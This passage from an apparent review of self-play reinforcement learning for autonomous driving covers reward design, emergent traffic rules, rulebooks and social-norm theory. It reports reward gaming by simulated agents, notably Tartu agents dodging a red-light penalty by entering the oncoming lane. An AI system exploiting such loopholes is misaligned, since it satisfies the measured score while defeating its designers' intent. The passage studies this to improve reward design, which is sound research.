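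The researchers had to change the simulated world to make up for some of the reward's weaknesses. The reward for reaching a goal counts for less the later it comes, so running a long red light can score better than waiting, even with the penalty. The researchers therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less during training. They report that the agents still waited at the much longer lights used in some tests.

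#### Scale and results

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under 10 days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers then tested one trained policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has hand-designed hazards on long simulated routes, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes that start from recorded traffic.

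| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan (Val14 scenes) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that in five of them the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash. Most of the others happened because a simulated car drove into the policy's car or because the scene began with a collision.

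In both the nuPlan and Waymax tests, the surrounding cars start where real cars were and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead. The paper is therefore only partly right to describe these as tests among human drivers. The results show that the policy handles human road layouts and traffic patterns, but they are weaker evidence that it can negotiate with people.

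The paper's best-known figure, from tests in Gigaflow's own simulator, is 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. However, the simulator ran 50 cars at a time, all using the same policy with weights chosen for safety. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and made every vehicle look 10 centimetres larger on each side to the other drivers. Because all the cars used the same policy, the tests could not detect the clashes that appear in cross-play.

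#### How the driving side gets in

Gigaflow uses no recordings of human driving, but its map encodes the driving side by giving every lane a heading. Each agent observes the angle between that heading and its own, and the alignment term penalises driving the wrong way. The waypoints also follow the direction of traffic, because the simulator places each one where the lane heading is within 60 degrees of the heading at the previous waypoint. For each map point it observes, an agent also receives the distance to the next goal along the road network, which the simulator calculates in advance.

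The starting positions, by contrast, don't show agents which way to drive, because cars start at random angles and some face oncoming traffic. The simulator also mirrors its maps at random, which turns a right-hand road into a left-hand one. An agent that always kept right would often be wrong, so the agents learn to follow the lane's direction, whichever side that puts them on. This fits Gigaflow's good result on nuPlan, whose scenes include left-hand traffic in Singapore.

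The agents learn without human trajectories, but calling this "without human data" is misleading because human driving conventions still reach them through the lane headings, the alignment term, and the routes and waypoints based on those headings. Without these, nothing in training would favor one side of the road over the other.

### TerraZero and DriveZero

Two systems from 2026 use real maps and encode more of the driving convention in their starting conditions. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play simulator from the company Applied Intuition. *DriveZero* (Xiaomi EV, 2026) describes a planner that drives from camera images and learns from DriveRL, a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning on exact positions instead of images.

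| | Gigaflow | TerraZero | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | Synthetic, mirrored at random | Mostly real | Real |
| Starting heading | Random | Along the lane | As in a recorded scene |
| Goals | Random points, linked by waypoints | Points further along the lane network | Places the recorded car later reached |
| Reward for lane use | Alignment and centring | Alignment and centring | Lane-crossing and centreline scores |

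#### TerraZero

TerraZero has no separate setting for left-hand or right-hand traffic, because the lane geometry contains that information. Cars start on a lane and face its legal direction. The simulator chooses a goal by following connected lanes forward, and it rejects goals behind the car. By the published formula, a car that faces the wrong way loses up to 0.08 points every tenth of a second. At that maximum rate, it loses more in two seconds than the 1 point it gets for reaching a goal.

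Wu and colleagues report "emergent left-hand-traffic driving without explicit supervision". A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The researchers conclude that the policy follows the local lanes instead of a fixed side. That ability is useful, but the policy got the left-hand convention from the map's lane directions rather than inferring it.

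TerraZero's results on InterPlan also provide evidence on the swerve problem. InterPlan is a benchmark of altered nuPlan scenes that include roadworks, stopped vehicles to edge around, and overtaking with oncoming traffic. TerraZero scored 70.87, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner. Its training scenes contained many traffic cones, crashed cars and other obstacles, so the policy had trained on situations where staying in the lane was the wrong choice. On a larger set of InterPlan scenes, it scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault but only 67.1 for progress along the route.

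#### DriveZero

DriveRL's reward combines its terms differently. At each step, five times a second, the agent receives

*r* = *h* + (1 − *d*) × (*g* + *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃*q*₄*q*₅*q*₆ / 110).

Here *h* is a penalty for a collision (−1) or for leaving the road (−2 or worse), *g* is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal, and *d* is 1 if a serious failure ends the run and 0 otherwise. The six *q* scores, each between 0 and 1, cover lane crossing, distance from the centreline, kerbs, comfort, time to a possible collision, and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a car can't make up for a zero on one by doing well on the others.

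Multiplication also limits how much a swerve can reduce the reward, which makes the conflict between the van and roadworks cases milder but doesn't remove it. If entering the oncoming lane reduces the lane-crossing score to 0, each step there loses at most 1/110 of a point. The 4-second swerve around the van then loses at most 0.18, and the 0.5 bonus for reaching the goal makes it worthwhile. For the 20-second roadworks, the loss could reach 0.91, and a car that stopped could score more.

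Of the three systems, DriveRL takes the most from human drivers. Every training world begins as a recorded scene, and its goals are based on positions the human driver later reached, though DriveRL doesn't copy the driver's steering. Xiaomi EV reports that DriveRL scored 94.25 on the nuPlan scenes where Gigaflow scored 93.8 and TerraZero 94.19. The scores are so close that how each system gets its driving side seems to make little difference on this benchmark.

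The reward has no penalty for running a red light. When the developers added one in a separate experiment, the share of scenes in which the policy, but not the human driver, ran a red light fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. The policy's score also fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points on all six versions of the nuPlan benchmark, because nuPlan doesn't count red lights.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Problems like these were common in earlier work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks. The two-car road can illustrate most of them.

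1. **Unsafe shaping.** A reward should measure outcomes, and any guidance on how to achieve them needs a justification. The alignment and oncoming-lane terms are both shaping, because neither measures harm or progress.
2. **Wrong order of preference.** If people agree that one trip is better than another, it should score higher. The reward with *c* = 5 fails, because hitting the van scores more than driving around it.
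3. **Wrong tolerance of risk.** The designer calculates how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score more, and compares the result with what people accept.
4. **Loopholes.** An agent may find a way to collect points without doing the task, such as driving in circles to earn a reward for progress.
5. **Missing terms.** An agent has no reason to care about anything the reward leaves out, such as red lights in DriveRL.
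6. **Redundant terms.** Two terms may penalise the same thing. A car on the wrong side of the two-car road pays under both the alignment and the oncoming-lane terms.
7. **Trial and error.** Adjusting the weights until the agent drives well may produce a reward that works only with one algorithm or in one set of tests.
8. **Incomplete description.** Other researchers can't check a reward if the paper leaves out parts of it.

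The third check uses a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that the other trips crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

score(parked) = *p* × score(success) + (1 − *p*) × score(crash).

On the two-car road, a car that stays parked for 60 seconds scores −6, a success scores 8 and a crash halfway scores −11. Driving therefore has a higher expected score than staying parked whenever the probability of success, *p*, is above 5/19, or about 26%. Even a car that crashes on 70% of its trips scores better by driving. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 points lowers the break-even crash rate to about 1.4%, which is still far higher than the rate for human drivers.

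At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, such as penalties for changing lanes or for overlapping the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the shaped rewards in detail, and none came with a guarantee that the shaping was safe. Under seven of the nine rewards for which they could make the comparison, a trip that crashed halfway scored higher than leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

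#### What has changed since

Newer papers do better on several checks. Gigaflow and TerraZero publish long tables of their reward terms. Both train on a range of weights, which reduces the need to find one correct set in advance. TerraZero also counts a goal only if the car arrives at less than 3 metres per second, so a car can't earn the reward by racing past. But shaping remains standard, and all three systems reward cars for staying near the middle of a lane.

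The newer rewards still appear to allow reckless driving under the risk calculation. In Gigaflow's safety test, reaching a goal earned 1 point and a collision took away at least 3. If a parked car scores about 0 and a trip has a single goal, then with a 3-point penalty, driving scores better than parking when more than three out of four trips succeed. Yet the trained cars drove 3 million kilometres between incidents.

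The two figures are compatible because the calculation gives the crash rate at which driving scores no better than parking, while training optimises for the highest score. If a careful driver can reach the same goals, each crash loses 4 points for no gain, so training pushes crashes towards zero. The weights matter most when caution slows progress, as in fog or at a busy junction. A reward that fails this check may therefore produce safe driving in ordinary traffic but bad decisions in those situations.

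Designers also have a practical reason to start with a low collision penalty, since a high one may teach the agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty to its proper value as the agent improves, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in their grid town.

### Rules as constraints and rankings

Weighted rewards let an agent trade a violation for enough progress. Some engineers instead set limits that no amount of progress can override. One well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines a minimum gap to the car ahead:

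*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*f² / 2*b*₂

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*₁, while the front car brakes hard at *b*₂. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b*₁ = 4 and *b*₂ = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 56.5 metres. The simpler formula from earlier, which assumes equal braking, gives 20 metres. If the gap falls below the required distance, the rear car must brake, even if its planner would do something else.

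The driving side also enters this system through the map. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, the model assumes that the car going in the lane's legal direction will brake more gently than the one going the wrong way, so the formula requires identifying which car is going the wrong way.

Absolute limits have their own version of the van problem. A car that may never enter the oncoming lane will wait behind the van for ever. Censi and colleagues offer a way around this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly a trip violates it, and the designer ranks the rules. A lower rule matters only when the higher ones don't decide between two trips. For the two-car road, a designer could use this order:

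1. Don't hit anything.
2. Reach the destination.
3. Stay out of the oncoming lane.
4. Arrive quickly.

On a clear road, the third rule keeps the car on the legal side, even if the wrong side would be faster. When the van blocks the lane, waiting violates the second rule, so the car goes around. It also passes the 20-second roadworks, which no single penalty could allow while also removing the keep-left equilibrium. The order of the rules still matters, because the car waits forever again if the designer swaps the second and third. Rankings also can't express trade-offs, such as accepting a tiny violation to save an hour, unless the designer splits the rules more finely.

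Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, brings the rules closer to the wording of the law. A simple rule for the two-car road would be

G (in oncoming lane → own lane blocked),

where G means "at all times" and the arrow means "only if". A computer can check any recorded or planned trip against such a formula. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules in this way. One of them says that a car may not drive faster than the traffic to its left, with exceptions such as queues. Britain would need the mirror image of that rule. Legal phrases such as "sufficient distance" are harder to translate, because the programmer has to choose a number that the legislature left open.

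### The case for and against explicit rules

The strongest argument for writing conventions down is that people can inspect and change them. A regulator can read a lane direction on a map or a rule in a rulebook, but can't find "keep right" among the millions of numbers in a neural network. If a country switched sides of the road, as Sweden did in 1967, engineers could reverse the lane directions overnight, and a policy trained on mirrored maps might need no retraining. When a car breaks the law, written rules also help people tell whether the designers specified the wrong behaviour or the car failed to follow its specification.

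However, inspecting a reward doesn't reliably show how the agent will behave. DriveRL still ran red lights in 2.03% of the relevant scenes after its developers added a penalty for doing so. A constraint that checks every planned movement gives a firmer guarantee, but only if the car's sensors and map are correct.

A serious drawback of writing conventions into rewards and maps is the amount of work it takes. TerraZero has 23 adjustable reward parameters and needs detailed maps of lanes, junctions and signals, so developers can't use it where such maps don't exist. Each new rule also brings exceptions and possible loopholes. For example, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen found that agents could exploit a gap in a penalty for red lights. Recordings of human drivers can replace some of this tuning, but developers have to collect them first.

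Missing terms are harder to deal with, because designers can only encode rules they have noticed. Traffic codes list the official rules but contain much less about how long to wait before edging into a busy junction, or what a flash of the headlights means in a particular city.

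## Which traffic rules appear without being rewarded

Agents trained only to arrive quickly without crashing can learn to keep to lanes, leave gaps and take turns going through junctions, although their reward has no term for any of these. They mostly learn the functional part of a rule. The arbitrary part, such as which signal means "stop", is either determined by chance or doesn't appear. Some useful rules also don't appear, because an agent that can see every other car gains nothing by following them.

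### Seven behaviours from one simple reward

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, gave an early demonstration. Their agents drove at a simulated four-way junction, on a one-way highway and at junctions copied from real maps. The reward had four parts:

- 1 point for reaching the destination
- −1 point for a collision or for leaving the road, and a collision also ends that car's run
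- a small penalty for abrupt changes of action
- a penalty at every step of (1/*T*) × (remaining distance / distance at the start), where *T* is the number of steps in a run

Because of the last term, delay reduces a car's reward. When two cars collide, both lose the same amount of reward, whoever caused the collision. One neural network controls all the cars and is trained to maximise their total reward, so it can learn a habit that delays one car a little but helps the others more.

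Each car has a simulated lidar, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions, up to 50 metres away. The researchers randomly deleted a chosen share of the measurements at every step to make the lidar unreliable. A car facing a nearby traffic signal also receives a number for the signal's state (0, 0.5 or 1), but no information about what the number means. In the experiments on lanes and fast lanes, the network chose each car's path and acceleration. In most other experiments, cars followed a fixed path and the network controlled only their acceleration.

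Seven behaviours emerged:

| Behaviour | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Drove on in one signal state and stopped in another |
| Lanes | Kept to one side of the road, in two lanes when traffic was dense |
| Right of way | Left the junction in order of arrival about 85% of the time |
| Signalling | Used a one-bit message that was related to their heading |
| Fast lanes | Sorted themselves across the highway by speed |
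| Safe distance | Kept the required gap 98.45% of the time |
| Crosswalks | Slowed down, and mostly stayed more than 6 metres from pedestrians |

### The effect of poor sensors and dense traffic

The number of cars was one of two conditions that made the agents' driving more orderly. A car that trained alone had no need to follow the signals, and agents that trained in denser traffic disobeyed them less often. The agents circled the middle of the junction as if it were a roundabout when there were few cars, but kept to lanes when there were eight.

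The other condition was lidar noise. Agents with accurate sensors drove aggressively and could cross safely on red by watching for gaps, while agents with noisy sensors obeyed the signals more. Agents also kept to lanes more consistently when the lidar lost 25% or 50% of its measurements, but at 75% training worked poorly and the lanes became less clear. The one-bit message, which each car could receive only from the car in front, carried more information about the sender's heading when the sensors were worse.

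A short calculation with this reward shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a car halfway to its destination meets a red light and would have to wait for a tenth of the run. Waiting lowers its reward by ½ × 1/10 = 0.05 points. A crash lowers it by about 2 points, because the car receives the penalty and also loses the point for arriving. Let *q* be the chance that another car is crossing, and *m* the chance of failing to notice that car in time. Ignoring the light lowers the reward by 2*qm* points on average, so stopping is better only if *qm* is above 0.025.

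A car alone on the map (*q* = 0) or one with perfect sensors (*m* close to 0) has no reason to stop at a red light. When there is crossing traffic at half of all red lights, a car should stop if it would miss more than 5% of that traffic. The light is a substitute for seeing the other car. It works only if drivers on the other road respond to it too, so obeying it is a convention as well as a precaution.

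Crowds of simulated pedestrians also become more orderly as they grow denser. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play, with no reward for walking in groups. With 1,024 pedestrians in a scene instead of 64, more of them walked close to companions, and neighbours moved in more similar directions. This is weaker evidence than the junction experiments, because pavements and crosswalks already send walkers the same way. The researchers compared the crowds only with pedestrians who stood still.

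### Where the results differ from human traffic

The arbitrary parts of these rules did not reliably match human practice. Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained network drive and match its three signal states to red, yellow and green before they could plot how well the agents obeyed the signals. There are six possible matches, so the researchers supplied up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information that training had not determined. At a real junction, where the meanings of the colours are fixed, such a network might stop at green and drive through red.

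The researchers gave each car a rating that limited its speed and acceleration. The faster cars settled on the right and the slower ones on the left, so slow cars no longer held up fast ones. Japan also has its fast lane on the right, but most countries, including the United States and Germany, have it on the left. Human drivers have a reason for their choice, since motorway exits are usually on the side where slow traffic drives. The simulated highway had no exits or oncoming traffic, so either arrangement worked.

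In the eight-car junction experiment, the agents kept right. Mirrored driving, with every car keeping left, would have earned the same reward, as with the two driving sides that Lerer and Peysakhovich found in their grid town. No country's usual rules combine right-hand traffic, as seen at the junction, with a right-hand fast lane, as seen on the highway.

#### Who goes first

The figure for right of way, 85.25% with a spread of 8.9 points, measures how often the first car to arrive at a junction is also the first to leave. Pal and colleagues justify this standard by noting that serving equal tasks in order of arrival minimises the average wait. That is correct, but other rules are often equally good.

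Suppose each car needs 4 seconds to cross and only one can cross at a time. Car A arrives at 0 seconds and car B at 1 second. If A goes first, the total wait is 3 seconds. If A lets B go first, the total is 5, because the junction stands empty until B arrives. Now suppose a third car occupies the junction until 4 seconds, A arrives at 1 second and B at 2. The total wait for A and B is 9 seconds whichever goes first. Going in order of arrival therefore reduces the total wait at an empty junction but is arbitrary in a queue, where priority to the car on the right would work equally well. American four-way stops use order of arrival, while many European junctions without signs use priority to the right.

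The 85% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a car that arrives ten seconds before another will normally leave first under any rule. The test junction had traffic signals too, so some of the remaining 15% may be cars that correctly waited at a red light.

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) provides a cleaner test. It simulated a junction 1,000 times with equal traffic on both roads. North–south vehicles learned to go and east–west vehicles learned to stop in 508 runs, and the reverse happened in the other 492. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times would give a less even split more often than not, so these results don't suggest a bias towards either convention.

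The researchers then gave the north–south road 30% more traffic. The choice of which road goes first now affected the average delay, and in training the vehicles settled on letting the busier road go first, which reduces that delay.

#### How safe is the safe distance?

The agents kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic. The agents were therefore too close 1.55% of the time, 3.5 times as often as the human drivers (0.44%).

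The limit is lenient. Pal and colleagues define the safe distance as Δ*s*²/2*a*, where Δ*s* is the difference between the two cars' speeds and *a* is the hardest possible braking. This assumes that the front car keeps its speed. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the required gap is 0, so a car one metre behind another counts as safe. The earlier formula, which allows for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, requires 30 metres. The result therefore shows that the agents rarely closed in on another car too fast to avoid it, but not that they learned to keep a human following distance.

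### A test on the streets of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a real car. The map has 436 kilometres of lanes, with roundabouts, traffic lights and small residential junctions where the car on the right has priority. Each training episode puts 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, into a square 200 metres wide. Parked cars line the roads, and pedestrians cross along fixed paths.

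The reward closely follows Gigaflow's, with 0.25 points for each waypoint and a penalty for crossing the line at a red light. As in Gigaflow, the map and the reward's lane terms determine which side of the road the agents drive on. The reward has no term for yielding to another car, stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross, so the experiment can test whether these rules emerge without being rewarded.

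The researchers deliberately left out a stop-sign penalty because their map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. They wanted a car to stop at such a line only when it had to let another vehicle pass.

The researchers trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, Deep Sets and a Transformer. Deep Sets summarises each type of observation separately, while the Transformer can relate every observed object to every other. They then had the Transformer drive through scenarios designed to test particular rules.

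#### Turning from the correct lane

In 128 scenarios, a car started in the wrong lane for a turn it had to make. It changed lanes before the turn in all but one. It moved over only 1 to 3 seconds before left turns, but usually did so almost immediately when it had to turn right.

Much of this apparently emergent rule probably comes from the map. The simulator places waypoints along a network that connects two lanes only if a vehicle may legally drive from one to the other. A car has to pass close to those waypoints to earn points, so the reward already favours the correct lane.

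#### Priority at junctions

In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, and they would have collided if both had kept their speed. No collisions occurred, so the agents had learned that one of them must give way. But the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases, although it had priority, and the car on the side road yielded in the other 41%.

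That is about 37 cases against 26, a split that could easily arise by chance if both outcomes were equally likely. But the individual outcomes were not random. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one scenario, so something else must have decided the rest, most likely the cars' positions and speeds.

The agents here learned that one car should wait for the other, but they did not learn the legally correct order. With only two cars, which one waits makes little difference to the total delay. Giving priority to a main road reduces the average delay when that road carries more traffic, as in the simulation with unequal flows, but each agent in Tartu was trained on its own reward, not on the average delay in the city.

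#### Pedestrians

The car stopped in 39% of the 64 scenarios in which a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian walked across, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%.

The difference between 39% and 85% fits the incentives. A pedestrian already on the road is an obstacle the car has to avoid, but a car that drives past someone standing on the pavement loses nothing unless that person steps out. Pal and colleagues' crosswalk experiment also used pedestrians who were already walking, so it shows that agents avoid people on the road but doesn't show that they stop to let people cross.

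### Stop signs and red lights

Sisask and colleagues also tested both networks on CARLA, the benchmark with long simulated routes. Its rules are stricter than those in the agents' training, because a car must stop at every stop sign, even on an empty road. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and sorted them into three groups:

| Share | What happened |
|---|---|
| 62% | No other car was present, or none that mattered for the manoeuvre |
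| 24% | The car stopped to let another pass, but before or after the sign |
| 14% | The car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation |

In most of these cases, the agent drove sensibly but still broke the rule. The last group of about 16 cases shows that avoiding collisions was not a complete substitute for the rule either.

The red-light violations had a different cause. The researchers examined 110 of them and estimated that 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, a car lost points only if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if a car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

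In the other 16%, the agents avoided the penalty for running a red light by swerving into the oncoming lane and entering the junction from there. This worked because the simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, so a car in the oncoming lane doesn't cross it.

The reward weights made this detour through the oncoming lane attractive. At the settings used in the tests, the penalty for crossing a red line was 1 point. The penalty for driving the wrong way in the oncoming lane was about 0.25 points per second, if the simulator measures a car's direction against the lane it is in. A car that was not going to wait therefore lost fewer points by making a brief detour. The red-line penalty had taught the agents to avoid a line on the map, which they could do without stopping for the red light.

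### Why the scores fall short of Gigaflow's

The Tartu agents scored far below Gigaflow on all three sets of CARLA routes, and less far below it on Waymax:

| Benchmark | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

On CARLA, the Transformer trails Gigaflow more because it breaks traffic rules than because it crashes. Depending on the routes, it collided with other vehicles 0.02 to 0.10 times per kilometre, against 0 to 0.08 for Gigaflow. It committed 2.2 to 3.7 red-light violations and 0.6 to 2.1 stop-sign violations per kilometre, against at most 0.04 and 0.03 respectively for Gigaflow. On Waymax, whose score doesn't penalise these violations, the Transformer's weakness was collisions, which occurred in 2.2% of scenes,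 about five times Gigaflow's rate.

Gigaflow's clean record at stop signs doesn't prove that stopping can emerge with enough training, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their reward inconsistently. Their main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the formulas in the appendix penalise only red lights. If the main text is right, Gigaflow's agents stopped because they were trained to. The red-light gap is also partly unexplained, since Sisask and colleagues believe they modelled the lights in much the same way.

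Differences in training explain some of the rest. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, whereas the Tartu agents had never driven on them and sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns. Gigaflow's networks also have about ten times as many parameters and trained on 9,500 years of driving, compared with 630 years for Deep Sets and 57 for the Transformer.

More training helps with some kinds of coordination. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested how their agents merged when an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 10 billion training steps, cars from the far lane still sometimes failed. After 100 billion steps, or about 950 years of driving, every car got through. Neither Tartu network trained for that long. But if stopping at a sign on an empty road earns no reward, longer training gives a car no incentive to do it.

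Some failures came from meeting cars the agents had not trained with. The Tartu agents became stuck in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. In some cases, an agent pulled out to pass a vehicle while a CARLA-controlled car was approaching from the front. Both braked, and neither made way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their agents relied too heavily on cooperation from other vehicles. In self-play, the approaching car would have been a copy of the agent with the same habits, so training gave the agents little practice with a driver who waits.

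### What makes a rule emerge

A rule can emerge only if following it increases the agent's total reward. Collisions and delays reduce that reward, so agents have an incentive to keep gaps, stay in lanes and take turns. They have no such incentive to stop on an empty road or let a waiting pedestrian cross, because doing so takes time without reducing risk.

A useful rule may not emerge if agents can get the same benefit from what they observe directly. This may explain why the Tartu agents ignored stop lines. They received the exact positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, including any behind buildings, so they did not need a line to warn them about hidden traffic. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and detection errors because real sensors have these limits. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that this change might also make the agents rely more on road markings. Even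 then, the agents might learn that the car without a stop line should yield, since that habit could also prevent crashes.

For agents to obey signals without being rewarded for it, the signals must also carry information about what other drivers will do. In the Tartu simulator, each light starts in a random state and changes at random times, and in half of all episodes the lights are off. A green light is therefore poor evidence that the crossing traffic has a red one. Gigaflow also randomises the timing of each light independently. This prepares agents for faulty lights, but it removes most of the benefit that could make obedience emerge by itself, so obedience has to come from the penalty for crossing on red.

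Newer systems rely less on rules emerging without reward. In TerraZero, Wu and colleagues directly penalise violations of the main driving rules, and the simulator can also stop or remove the offender. In SHRED, Chang and colleagues double a car's collision penalty when it hits a pedestrian, and they reward pedestrians for using pavements and crosswalks. They still warn that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward leaves them out.

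### Obeying a rule only when it helps

The Tartu agents arguably learned everything important about stop signs, since they usually stopped when another car was coming. The researchers wanted them to treat the signs as yield signs, and by that standard the 62% of violations that occurred without relevant traffic were not mistakes.

The priority tests are evidence against this view. A driver who had learned to yield at the line would let traffic on the main road go first, but the agents did so in only 41% of cases. They had learned to avoid the other car and would have done so without the sign.

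Two tests can distinguish a learned rule from a habit that happens to agree with it. The first is to remove the sign but keep the traffic, which should change how a driver who follows the sign behaves. The Tartu agents almost never changed their behaviour. The second is to keep the sign and remove the traffic. A driver who has learned the stop-sign rule should still stop, but the Tartu agents often drove on. Pal and colleagues' agents did better on the first test, because their acceleration near the junction depended on the state of the signal. Their results on the second are inconclusive, because the cars that ignored signals on empty roads had also been trained without other traffic.

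A stop sign protects against cars that the driver has not noticed. An agent that stops only when it detects another car loses this protection when its sensors fail. Other drivers also depend on the rule. Someone on a main road keeps their speed because they expect cars on side roads to wait, much as Lewis's drivers expect oncoming traffic to keep to its own side. Agents that use position and speed to decide who yields can avoid crashing into each other but still surprise that driver. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls such habits "effective but alien driving conventions".

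Sisask and colleagues suggest teaching the missing rules through extra rewards or imitation. A penalty for driving through the junction on red would close the loophole in the oncoming lane. Yielding is harder to reward, because they have not found a general algorithm for detecting whether a car has yielded. For that rule, they suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers.

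## Unwritten driving norms, common habits and the law

Much of what drivers do is not in any traffic code. Some of it follows social norms, which other drivers expect and may enforce by honking. Some is only habit, and some is illegal. Recordings of traffic include all of this behaviour without labels, so an agent that copies them learns to roll through stop signs as well as to take turns with other drivers. Designers also need to know what people expect of each other and what the law requires to decide what an agent should copy.

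### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by what people believe about each other. A rule is a social norm in a group if its members have:

1. **Empirical expectations.** They believe that a large enough part of the group follows the rule.
2. **Normative expectations.** They believe that a large enough part of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't.
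3. **A conditional preference.** They prefer to follow the rule if they hold both expectations, but not otherwise.

"Large enough" differs from person to person. One driver may let merging cars in if she thinks half of all drivers do, while another may do so only if he thinks nearly everyone does. Each acts on their own estimate, which may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives an earlier version of Bicchieri's definition, in which punishment is optional. Some people conform just because they accept that others are entitled to expect them to.

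Following a social norm often means acting against one's immediate interest. Suppose two drivers meet at a jammed junction. Each can wait behind the line or enter and risk blocking the other. If both wait, each gets 3 points. If only one enters, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both enter, each gets 2. Each driver gets more points by entering, whatever the other does, so both enter, although both would do better if both waited.

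Now suppose that a driver who waits honks at one who enters, and that this embarrassment costs the offender 2 points:

| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A enters | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A driver now does best to wait if the other driver waits, and still does best to enter if the other enters. Bicchieri argues that norms generally turn a conflict of interests into a coordination game like this one, with one equilibrium where everyone follows the norm and another where nobody does.

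#### Habits, conventions and laws

Bicchieri's conditions give a test for telling norms apart from conventions and habits:

| | Would people still do it if they thought others didn't? | Would people still do it if they thought nobody cared whether they did? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Yes | Yes |
| Convention | No | Yes |
| Social norm | No | No |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a habit, which doesn't depend on whether the neighbours do it. Keeping right depends on what other drivers do, so it is a convention by this test and by Lewis's definition. American drivers would keep right even if nobody thought they ought to, because they want to avoid a crash.

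Bicchieri also distinguishes conventions from norms by who is harmed when someone breaks them. Someone who breaks a convention harms themselves but does others almost no harm, whereas breaking a norm harms the group. This distinction works for table manners but not for which side of the road to drive on, since a wrong-way driver endangers everyone they meet. The test based on expectations is more useful in traffic.

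A law is an explicit rule that a state sets and backs with formal penalties. It can support or contradict a convention or norm, and it can exist even when hardly anyone obeys it. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) notes that norms sometimes appear in formal laws, such as the one on which side of the road to drive on, but can influence people without being written down.

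Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors reject the view that norms depend on what people expect others to do. They hold that a norm exists when a significant share of a group personally supports a principle and a significant share knows this. Their account and Bicchieri's disagree about norms that nobody likes. Suppose most drivers on a road would prefer to keep to the speed limit, but each believes that the others want them to hurry, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Hurrying can be a norm on Bicchieri's account, but not on Brennan's, because too few drivers personally support it. The observable traffic would be the same whichever account is right.

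### Five cases

#### The Pittsburgh left

In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes before the oncoming traffic, and the oncoming driver waits to let them. Pennsylvania law instead requires a driver turning left to yield to oncoming vehicles that are close enough to be a hazard.

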